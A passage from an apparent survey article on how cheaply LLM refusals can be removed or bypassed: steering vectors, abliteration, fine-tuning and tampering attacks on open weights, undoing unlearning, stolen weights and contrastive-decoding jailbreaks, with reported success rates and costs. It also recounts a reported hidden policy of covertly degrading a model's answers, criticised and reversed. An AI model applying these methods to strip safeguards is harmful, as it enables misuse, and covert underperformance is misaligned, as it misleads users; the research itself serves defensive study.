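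Even the best direction is not selective by itself. When the researchers used it alone to try to remove refusals only for hate speech in Llama 3.1 8B, refusals fell below 5% in all five categories of harmful request they tested. They therefore trained a small adapter on one layer. For an allowed prompt, the adapter learns to produce the steered activation, h − λr, where h is the original activation, r is the direction and λ sets the strength. For any other prompt, it learns to reproduce h. Because the adapter learns when to steer, the finished model needs no edits to its activations while it runs.

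To open two subjects, the provider adds their adapters together:

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

Each adapter has learned to do almost nothing outside its own subject, so adding two together should unlock both subjects and little else. The provider needs to train only ten adapters to cover all 1,023 combinations of ten subjects.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They removed the multiple-choice options and kept 590 questions that an older Llama model refused. The table gives the refusal rates of Llama 3.1 8B, which they measured by looking for typical refusal phrases:

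| Subject opened | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | Other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

Opening biology raised the model's accuracy on biology questions from 5% to 66%, and the other two subjects improved almost as much. The adapter's training data contained only prompts labelled by subject, with no answers, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. General performance barely changed. The average score on knowledge and mathematics was 69.8% before and at least 68.6% after.

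The whole procedure took about four and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card. This is a great advantage for a provider, but PALETTE doesn't check who is asking. Tan and colleagues assume that the provider has already verified the customer, keeps the adapters on its own servers and only gives customers answers. They call reliable authorisation an open problem and warn providers not to rely on PALETTE alone for safety. Someone with the weights could run the same procedure and put any subject they liked in the allowed set.

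### Leaks between subjects

Relaxing refusals in one subject also reduces them in others, mostly in related subjects. Relaxing them for chemistry lowered Llama's refusal rate on biology questions from 93% to about 75% and raised its correct biology answers from 5% to 18%. Cybersecurity refusals did not fall. A customer approved for chemistry would therefore also get some unapproved help with biology.

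Using PALETTE to open one subject reduces refusals in other subjects far less than using conditional activation steering, the method Tan and colleagues compared it with. Conditional activation steering applies a vector only when a request's activations resemble those of requests about a chosen subject. When they used it to make Llama answer cybersecurity questions, Llama refused only 12.3% of biology questions and 2.2% of chemistry questions, so the method had in effect opened all three subjects.

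Much of the difference comes from the disallowed prompts in the training data. The researchers run a short trial, find the disallowed prompts whose refusals weaken most, and train on those. Without this step, allowing hate speech in Llama cut the refusal rate for disinformation requests to 63.2%, compared with 85.7% with it. A provider therefore has to guess in advance which subjects are close to the one it is allowing.

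Combining adapters can make leaks worse. The adapters for disinformation and for sexual content each left Llama refusing over 90% of hate speech requests, but with both attached it refused only 68.9%. The mathematics allows for this. If adapter i changes an off-subject activation h by ΔWᵢh, then

‖ΔW₁h + … + ΔWₙh‖ ≤ ‖ΔW₁h‖ + … + ‖ΔWₙh‖,

so in the worst case the unwanted changes all add up. A customer with approval for many subjects may end up with a model that is looser in general, and a provider would have to test the combinations it sells as well as the separate adapters.

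### Steering that loosens refusals by accident

Operators also steer models for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as making them more truthful or less flattering. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how such vectors affect safety. They steered six open models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, and sent them 100 harmful requests.

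On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. When the researchers wrapped the requests in well-known jailbreak templates, some vectors raised the rate by over 30 points, and the largest rise was 57 points. Other vectors lowered it by up to 50 points. Averaged over all traits and strengths, steering changed Qwen 14B's rate by 3.3 points on plain requests and by 20.6 points with one of the templates.

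The two-number example suggests why the combination is so much stronger. A vector for some other trait, v = (−2.5, 0), lowers the score along r̂ by 1.5. The harmful request that scored 7.4 now scores 5.9, and the model still refuses. If a template also lowers the score by 1.5, the model refuses with either one alone, but using both lowers the score to 4.4, and the model answers.

Li and colleagues found good evidence for this explanation. In five of the six models, the overlap between a vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects under one template. The smallest model showed no clear relationship. But when they removed the overlapping part from each vector, the effects shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models. The averaged refusal direction therefore predicts which vectors are risky much better than it accounts for the damage.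 Li and colleagues suggest that other refusal directions are involved, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

A better repair may be to learn the harmful part of each vector separately and remove it, as *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes. These harmful parts are partly similar across traits. Removing the average of three of them from a sycophancy vector cut the rise in attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 10.6 points to 4.7, and the vector still had its intended effect.

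Even vectors in random directions can weaken refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added such vectors to models that had refused every harmful request, and the models then complied with 2% to 27% of those requests, depending on the model and the prompt. The later conference version lowers this range to 1% to 13%. Vectors for harmless concepts, such as France, were about as risky as random ones. Nobody could predict from a vector's label whether it would weaken refusals, so an operator has to test each one.

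Users of a steered model can benefit from these effects without changing its activations themselves. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examined vectors made from harmless data for purposes such as making a model more compliant or having it write in a standard data format. These vectors made the model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal and substantially raised the success of jailbreaks by people who could only send prompts. Using other people's vectors is also risky. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) found that an attacker can tamper with a vector so that it works as advertised on harmless prompts but weakens refusals of harmful ones.

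### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic at first planned to use steering, among other methods, to make Claude Fable 5 less helpful with requests about developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. In the system card released with the model on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said it would limit Fable's effectiveness on these requests through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (quoted in Willison (2026)). Parameter-efficient fine-tuning includes LoRA adapters. Fable would still answer the requests itself instead of falling back to Opus 4.8, and users would not be told about the limits. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

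The card gave two reasons for limiting this help. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most willing to break those terms.

Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which becomes less intelligent without notice to the user is misaligned. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. He also thought the policy had more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead than with safety.

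*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) includes other objections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried for researchers who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

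Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the launch and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would get a reason for the refusal. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden safeguard could be ready sooner and be narrower, with very few false alarms. Anthropic now thought that choosing the hidden one had been the wrong trade-off, and warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests for a while.

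The engineering argument is reasonable, because fallback notices let an attacker learn after every attempt whether the wording got past the filter, while an attacker facing a hidden safeguard has to judge from the quality of the answer. But an honest user has the same problem, and can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. Anyone who relied on Fable for machine-learning work would have had reason to doubt all of its answers, even though the safeguard would have affected very few of them. A steering vector might also have changed how readily Fable refused other requests, as steering vectors did in Li and colleagues' models.

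Lambert welcomed the change but thought it had not fully restored trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of work altogether.

### Who can steer

To apply a steering vector, a person has to run the model themselves, which anyone can do with an open-weight model, or use a service that lets customers edit activations. A few services have offered this. Korznikov and colleagues used one such service's public API to jailbreak a production model with a vector for a harmless concept.

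Researchers also combined 20 random vectors, each of which had made the model comply with the same request, into one vector that worked on many other requests. They needed permission to add vectors, but no harmful training data or access to the weights. A company that sells steering as a feature therefore gives its customers some of the power they would have if they held the weights.

Someone with only a chat window can't add a vector, but prompts change activations too. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, would suppress one of their refusal directions. The strings jailbroke the model 36% of the time. The search relied on calculations inside the model, so it required the weights, but an ordinary user could have typed the resulting strings.

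Hoscilowicz (2026) argues in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* that withholding the weights is the only widely used way for developers to keep this control for themselves. His experiments changed only prompts, so they don't test the claim about steering, but the other evidence supports it. The methods that make a model easy for its developer to steer work equally well for anyone else who can access its activations.

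A refusal vector would not switch off Claude Fable's filters. It could only weaken the refusals that Mythos still has.

A steering vector is more likely to work on OpenAI's pair, because the two models differ mostly in their training. Someone who could edit GPT-5.6 Sol's activations might get close to GPT-5.6-Cyber by suppressing Sol's refusals, but OpenAI's customers can't edit activations.

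## What does it cost to remove the restrictions from open weights?

Someone who has a model's weights can steer it while it runs, but they can also edit the weights and save the result as a new model that refuses less, whoever uses it and wherever it runs. The cost depends on how much of the model they have to change, and removing refusals requires changing very little of it.

### The first few words of an answer

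Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins, which they call shallow safety alignment. When they sent 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". For Gemma 7B, 96.7% began with "I am unable".

They first tested whether such an opening is enough to make a model look safe when it has had pretraining but no refusal training. Without a forced opening, the base version of Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the base version of Gemma to 85.4%. When every answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. A model can learn this pattern from ordinary text, where people who apologise for being unable to do something rarely go on to do it.

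The researchers then measured where in an answer the chat model differs from its base model. At each position in a harmful answer, they compared the two models' predictions for the next token using the KL divergence,

D = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)],

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token t. D is zero if the two models agree. Suppose that at the first word the chat model gives a 96% chance to a refusal and the base model gives it 10%. D is then about 2.0. If both models make the same prediction ten words into a harmful answer, D is 0 there. In the real models, D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

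An attacker can get past a chat model's refusal by writing the start of its answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the models' rate of harmful answers rose with the number of tokens supplied, from near zero to over 50%.

Fine-tuning makes the same change permanent. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test instructions before training, 22.4% after two training steps (each a single adjustment of the weights), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Training changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens far more than for later ones.

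Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example refusals start by refusing, so the data doesn't include answers that begin with part of a dangerous recipe and then stop. Reinforcement learning doesn't solve this, because it scores answers that the model itself generates. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained on what to do after one.

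Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more robust when a user supplies the opening of its answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training schedule that suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method over a whole answer, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that activations distinguish harmful from harmless text even deep into an answer, so the model has the information it would need to stop. The distinction is clearest when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

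All of this helps against a user who can only choose the opening, but someone who holds the weights can also train the later tokens. Qi and colleagues designed a form of fine-tuning that protects the first few tokens from large changes, but it works only if the person doing the training agrees to use it. A company that offers hosted fine-tuning can require it, but an attacker at home will use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

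### Undoing unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model, not just suppress its use. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added one public model, for a total of 65.

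They then attacked the models in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with activations or weights, for instance by deleting some weights or fine-tuning the model on biology papers or unrelated encyclopedia text. They measured success on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, where guessing scores about 25%. The table shows four of the methods, with the best result for each type of attack. The last column gives a conversation score from before any attack.

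| Model | Biology score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

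Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples restored nearly all of the second model's biology knowledge. Before that, someone testing the model with prompts alone would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by over 25 points.

The small amount of training suggests that the model recovered the knowledge rather than learning it afresh from the biology papers. The unlearning had used 1,600 biology texts, and undoing it took less than a tenth as many. So few papers seem unlikely to teach a model most of a broad subject in 16 steps. Judged by relearning speed, the capability was suppressed, although the developers of these methods had meant to remove it. Only TAR withstood the retraining, but the TAR model could barely hold a conversation.

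Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could help the developer of a closed model predict jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, using the five prompt attacks as stand-ins. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack did. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A developer can therefore use a short fine-tuning run as a cautious estimate of what prompts could bring out. The tampering attacks also took less computation than the leading prompt attacks.

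Predicting which models will be easiest to jailbreak is harder. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast based on other prompt attacks modestly raised its correlation with the true worst case, from 0.77 to 0.83. All 65 models came from one small Llama model, so the pattern may be weaker in other models. Nine models with refusal training were just as vulnerable to tampering, but that was too few to show a reliable correlation.

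### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm a capable attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with good engineers, dangerous training data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They played this attacker, using the larger version of gpt-oss and OpenAI's own training system.

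The team easily removed the refusals with some extra reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

They then tried to make the model better at biology by training it to use a web browser and giving it specialist questions and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had improved. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained one scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding faults in protocols.

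Training gpt-oss on 264 security puzzles hardly improved its hacking skills. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tests, so the team had no refusals to remove. Most failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach too soon, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in the skills needed to avoid them.

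The difference between the two subjects supports the distinction between suppressed and absent capability. Training recovered abilities that had been masked by refusals, but even OpenAI's best methods added little where the model wasn't good enough.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk. On the company's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on one test and lower on the rest. In outside tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio, the two were about level on average. That conclusion was reasonable for this model in August 2025, but it is weak evidence about later open models, which are far more capable. Wallace and colleagues also warned against judging each release only by how much it adds to the last, because a series of small steps could still lead to a dangerous model.

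Less than two weeks after OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a modified version of the smaller one. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*, this version does not reason step by step and gives less restricted responses. Morris trained a LoRA adapter on parts of three layers and merged it into the weights. According to his model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base*, the adapter has 60 million parameters, 0.3% of the model's 21 billion.

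The result behaves like a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. It is a poor substitute for a permissive version because it lacks the reasoning and instruction-following that make gpt-oss useful. It may also differ from the base model OpenAI started from. But it shows that a small change can undo much of the behaviour that a company adds after pretraining.

### Newer models and abliteration

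Many of the "uncensored" models that people share online have had no retraining at all. Their makers use abliteration, which permanently deletes the refusal direction. If r̂ is that direction and W is a matrix that contributes to the activations, the edited matrix is

W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW).

Whatever the input, the output of W′ has no component along r̂, so nobody has to edit the activations while the model runs.

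*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026) compared recent releases with their predecessors to see whether abliteration is becoming harder as developers improve their training. After abliteration, the newest OLMo model still refused much more often than the older one did. The newer Qwen and Gemma models kept somewhat more of their refusals than their predecessors, and the newer Mistral Small kept no more.

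One possible explanation fits well with shallow alignment. A model that almost always opens with "I cannot" may have a single refusal direction that is easy to delete, whereas one that refuses in many different ways may need several. Researchers have shown this in one small OLMo model, but the November study didn't measure it. A model that still refuses after one direction is deleted may also stop refusing after a few steps of fine-tuning.

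In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest fine-tuning tests so far. They attacked 21 open models with up to about eight billion weights, using nine methods, and tried 40 variations of each attack on each model. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

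At least one attack worked on every model. The best attack on each one scored above 0.74, and between 0.86 and 0.90 on ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights. Jailbreak-tuning, the kind of training that earlier produced compliant versions of closed models, was usually the most effective. Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests. After training on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B model.

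When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on how much ability a model could lose and pushed only for harmful answers, one Qwen model's accuracy on general questions fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with everything but gives little useful help, so its high attack success rate would exaggerate the danger.

Abliteration can have subtler side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared the official versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model with their abliterated versions on the same economic decisions. Abliteration made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident, although the same person had edited both models. Worse instruction-following did not explain the changes. The edited models were no better or worse at economics, but a user who only wants to remove the refusals also gets a model that makes different decisions.

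A user who runs a model at home may not need to edit the weights to get around its restrictions. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which includes tests on Qwen3.5-9B, argues that manipulating prompts or activations takes far fewer resources than editing weights and that developers of safeguards have given it too little attention.

### Tamper-resistant training

If refusals are this cheap to remove, a developer could try to make removing them expensive. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed TAR, in which the developer repeatedly plays the attacker during training. The training program makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how well the safeguard survived. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less next time. In simplified form, it looks for weights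 θ that minimise

average over attacks of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ · L_ability(θ).

The first term is large if the safeguard fails after an attack. The second is large if the model gets worse at ordinary tasks, and λ sets the balance between them.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps and that the model kept its harmless abilities. Six steps undid Llama 2's refusals, so this would be a big improvement. But the training can prepare a model only for attacks that resemble the simulated ones, and a real attacker can try others.

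A team led by Xiangyu Qi, who also led the work on shallow alignment, re-examined TAR and similar methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and broke the safeguards with simple variations of the fine-tuning attacks. The abstract cautions against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. The TAR paper thanks some of these critics for discussions, but its team doesn't appear to have published a separate reply.

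Later tests mostly support the critics. Hossain and colleagues attacked the TAR model its developers released. Its worst score for harmful answers was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama model's, a real but small improvement. But its accuracy on general questions was about 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from incorrectly formatted answers, but most came from wrong ones. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the other two.

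Attackers can also avoid fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tests abliteration and supplied openings on models with defences of this kind. The attacks raised success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the model and the test. The longer version of the study, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), covers TAR as well as SEAM, which is designed to make a model break down if someone fine-tunes it for harm. The study concludes that these defences are still shallow. They made it harder to recover the hidden behaviour by fine-tuning but left easier methods available.

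The defences may still be useful to companies that offer hosted fine-tuning, because these companies can limit how much a customer trains and screen out most harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues simulated these conditions with a weaker attack in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. After they tuned a defence called Booster against it, the attack's score on Qwen3 8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, none of the Booster or TAR versions they tried brought the score below 0.82.

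Part of the disagreement is about who does the testing. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred. Hoscilowicz regards tamper-resistant models as a deterrent, not a full defence, which seems right for now. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is more promising, because it often takes much more fine-tuning to undo, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

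### Published costs

Most of the published prices are from 2023, when models were much weaker. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists two early results. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2 Chat 70B with an adapter for under $200, and Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples for a similar attack. The table includes both alongside the other results and marks those from before 2025 as historical.

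| Study | Access | Examples or steps | Computing cost | Attack result | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Hosted fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 examples | Under $0.20 | Complied with nearly any harmful instruction | – |
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Weights of Llama 2 Chat 70B | – | Under $200 | Safety training undone | – |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Weights | About 100 examples | – | Safety training undone | – |
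| Qi and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Weights of Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 examples, 6 steps | – | Harmful answers up from 1.5% to 87.9% | – |
| Che and colleagues, 2025 | Weights of unlearned Llama 3 8B models | At most 128 examples, 16 steps | – | Biology score up from 26% to 66% for representation rerouting | – |
| Wallace and colleagues, 2025 | Weights of gpt-oss | Extra reinforcement learning | Up to seven figures assumed, including the training in biology and hacking | Refusals near 0% | Little or none on GPQA |
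| Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | Weights of 21 models | 40 variations of each attack | – | Harm score above 0.74 out of 1 on every model | At most a tenth of the general score |
| *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, 2026 | Weights of defended models | No training | Minimal | Success up from under 10% to 16–97% | – |

The success rates can't be compared across rows because the researchers used different requests and judges. The large budget for gpt-oss covers an attempt to make the model more dangerous, which cost far more than removing refusals and barely improved its hacking ability.

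The cost of a fine-tuning attack is the number of training steps times the price per step. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps on a fairly small model with filtered training data cost about $200, or two cents per step. At that price, a safeguard that survives 500 steps adds about $10 to the cost of an attack. Each step costs more on a larger model. Nobody knows how the number of steps will change, which the post treats as a crucial question for safeguards in general.

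Most users will never pay even these sums, because once somebody has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result, others can download it and need only know how to run an open model. The developer can't fix the problem afterwards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that an update to an open model works only if users choose to install it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rightly treats the safeguards of open models as much easier to remove than those of closed ones, because the provider of a closed model can check the training it lets customers do or stop offering it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting the release of weights is the wrong focus, because attackers have also removed refusals from closed models through hosted fine-tuning. Keeping the weights is indeed not enough to make a model safe if customers can train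 it. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that attackers may also use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

### Stolen weights

A closed model is as exposed as an open one if somebody steals its weights. Che and colleagues cite leaks as one reason why even developers who plan to offer only an API should test their models by tampering with them.

Filters that run outside the model are not part of its weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that the developer of an open model can't control who uses the weights or what goes into and comes out of the model. The same would be true of stolen weights, so a thief who copied the weights of Claude Fable would have Mythos. The thief might copy the classifiers too, but would have no reason to run them. Anthropic would also have no stored record of the thief's conversations to search for signs of misuse.

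The thief could try to remove Mythos's own refusals by fine-tuning or abliteration. Published tests of these methods cover much smaller models, so the cost for Mythos is uncertain. If the cost of Lermen and colleagues' attack rose in proportion to the number of weights, it would be under $3,000 for a model with a trillion weights. Even if it were a hundred times higher, a criminal group or government able to steal the files could probably afford it.

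Running the model would be a bigger obstacle for an ordinary criminal. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take two terabytes, far more than fits in the memory of any single graphics card. The thief would need a cluster of expensive machines, or would have to compress the model and lose some quality. Anyone who bought a copy would face the same problem.

Stealing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's restricted model, would be a less direct route, because it declines nearly all advanced cyber requests even without its filters. A thief would have to retrain it, which the results on open models suggest would be fairly cheap. The thief would still lack the skills OpenAI added to GPT-5.6-Cyber, and would have to steal that model separately to get them.

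Hoscilowicz describes an encryption technique that might one day reduce the damage by letting people run a model without being able to read or edit its weights, but it is still orders of magnitude too slow for large language models. Until something like it is practical, a company that separates its versions only with filters has to guard the restricted version as closely as the permissive one.

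## Does having both versions help an attacker more than having one?

An attacker who has both versions can give them the same input and compare the results. Because the two share a backbone, much of the difference comes from the restriction. The comparison can therefore help reveal what the developer changed to make the model refuse, which the attacker can't see from the restricted version alone.

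An attacker who can use the permissive version freely has little reason to attack the restricted one. Comparing the two is useful mainly to people whose permissive model is inadequate, for example because it is smaller or older than the model they want, or because it is a base model that doesn't reliably follow instructions. Claude Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so there is no difference inside the network to study. The weights of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber do differ, and that difference would contain information.

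### Comparing the probabilities of words

Before a model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose that both versions get the same harmful request, and that only three words could begin the answer:

| First word | Permissive version | Restricted version | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 10% | 91% | +2.2 |
| Sure | 60% | 6% | −2.3 |
| First | 30% | 3% | −2.3 |

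The last column is ln(restricted/permissive). "Sure" is twice as likely as "First" in both versions, so the safety training has changed whether the model answers but not how it would begin an answer. The restricted version alone can't show this, because the 6% probability it gives "Sure" could be due to safety training or to few answers beginning that way. On a harmless question the two versions would make nearly the same predictions, so the last column would be close to zero.

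Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, showed that an attacker can use this difference in reverse, pushing each prediction away from the safety-trained model without training anything. They tested four pairs of open models, each consisting of a model without safety training and its safety-trained version. Half of the requests were harmful and half were harmless, and two automatic classifiers judged the answers. The table gives the average share of harmful answers:

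| Model family | Safety-trained model alone | Original model alone | Original model contrasted with itself | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because both use a contrast but only the last uses the safety-trained model. Using that model as well added 5.6 to 10.1 percentage points, much less than the gap between the safety-trained model alone and the pair.

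The attacker in this experiment already had a permissive model and used the restricted one to make the permissive one more harmful. Zhou and colleagues argue that better safety training therefore gives an attacker more to reverse. When they trained a series of increasingly safe models, their claim held up to a point. With the safest models, the attack did much worse than training a model directly to be harmful, and it tended to produce very short answers. The classifiers measured whether text was harmful, not whether it was correct, so the results provide little evidence of how much technical help an attacker would get.

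A second attack from the same year applies the difference between two small models' predictions to a large model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, used a safe and an unsafe model with seven billion weights each to change the predictions of a safe model with 70 billion. Across five open models from three organisations, the method raised the rate of harmful answers to over 99% on two sets of test requests. The large model's answers were also more harmful than the small unsafe model's own.

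Refusal training is shallow, so the small models mostly change the first few words of the answer, and the large model continues from there with its own knowledge. Running the two small models added only about 20% to the computation.

The attacker doesn't need a permissive version from the developer. Zhao and colleagues mostly made their unsafe model by fine-tuning the small safe one, so anyone who can download a small restricted model can make a permissive version of it. The researchers also needed the large model's token probabilities, which they got by running that model themselves.

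These results are old and come from models far weaker than current ones. Researchers have since also used the same difference for safety work. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes penalising words that the base model favours more than the safety-trained one does. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the two models' predictions normally falls from about 1.8 early in an answer to about 0.5 later, and the penalty keeps it higher throughout. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the difference to make a fine-tuned model's rare failures common enough to measure. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses such differences to find out what a model was fine-tuned to do. It cites a section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that is about amplifying them.

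### A direct test of two versions against one

The closest test of whether two versions help an attacker more than one comes from research on deleting data. Suppose a company deletes somebody's medical records by retraining a model from scratch without them. Even though the new model was never trained on the records, its differences from the old model indicate what the company removed. People can find those differences if they still have the old model or saved its token probabilities.

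Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, gave an attacker the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often the attacker could recover the second half exactly:

| Data and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
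| WMDP, Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On MUSE, a test of unlearning, and WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, having both models always helped the attacker and sometimes more than doubled the success rate. The gain was smaller when the old model had memorised the passages more thoroughly, because it could then recite more of them unaided.

The old model corresponds to a permissive version and the new one to a restricted version that lacks some knowledge. An attacker with only the restricted version gets almost nothing, as expected. Adding the restricted version to the permissive one helps the attacker recover text that the permissive one has only partly memorized. This is good evidence about reciting text word for word, but it doesn't establish that having both versions would also help with a task such as writing an exploit.

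### When the service returns only text

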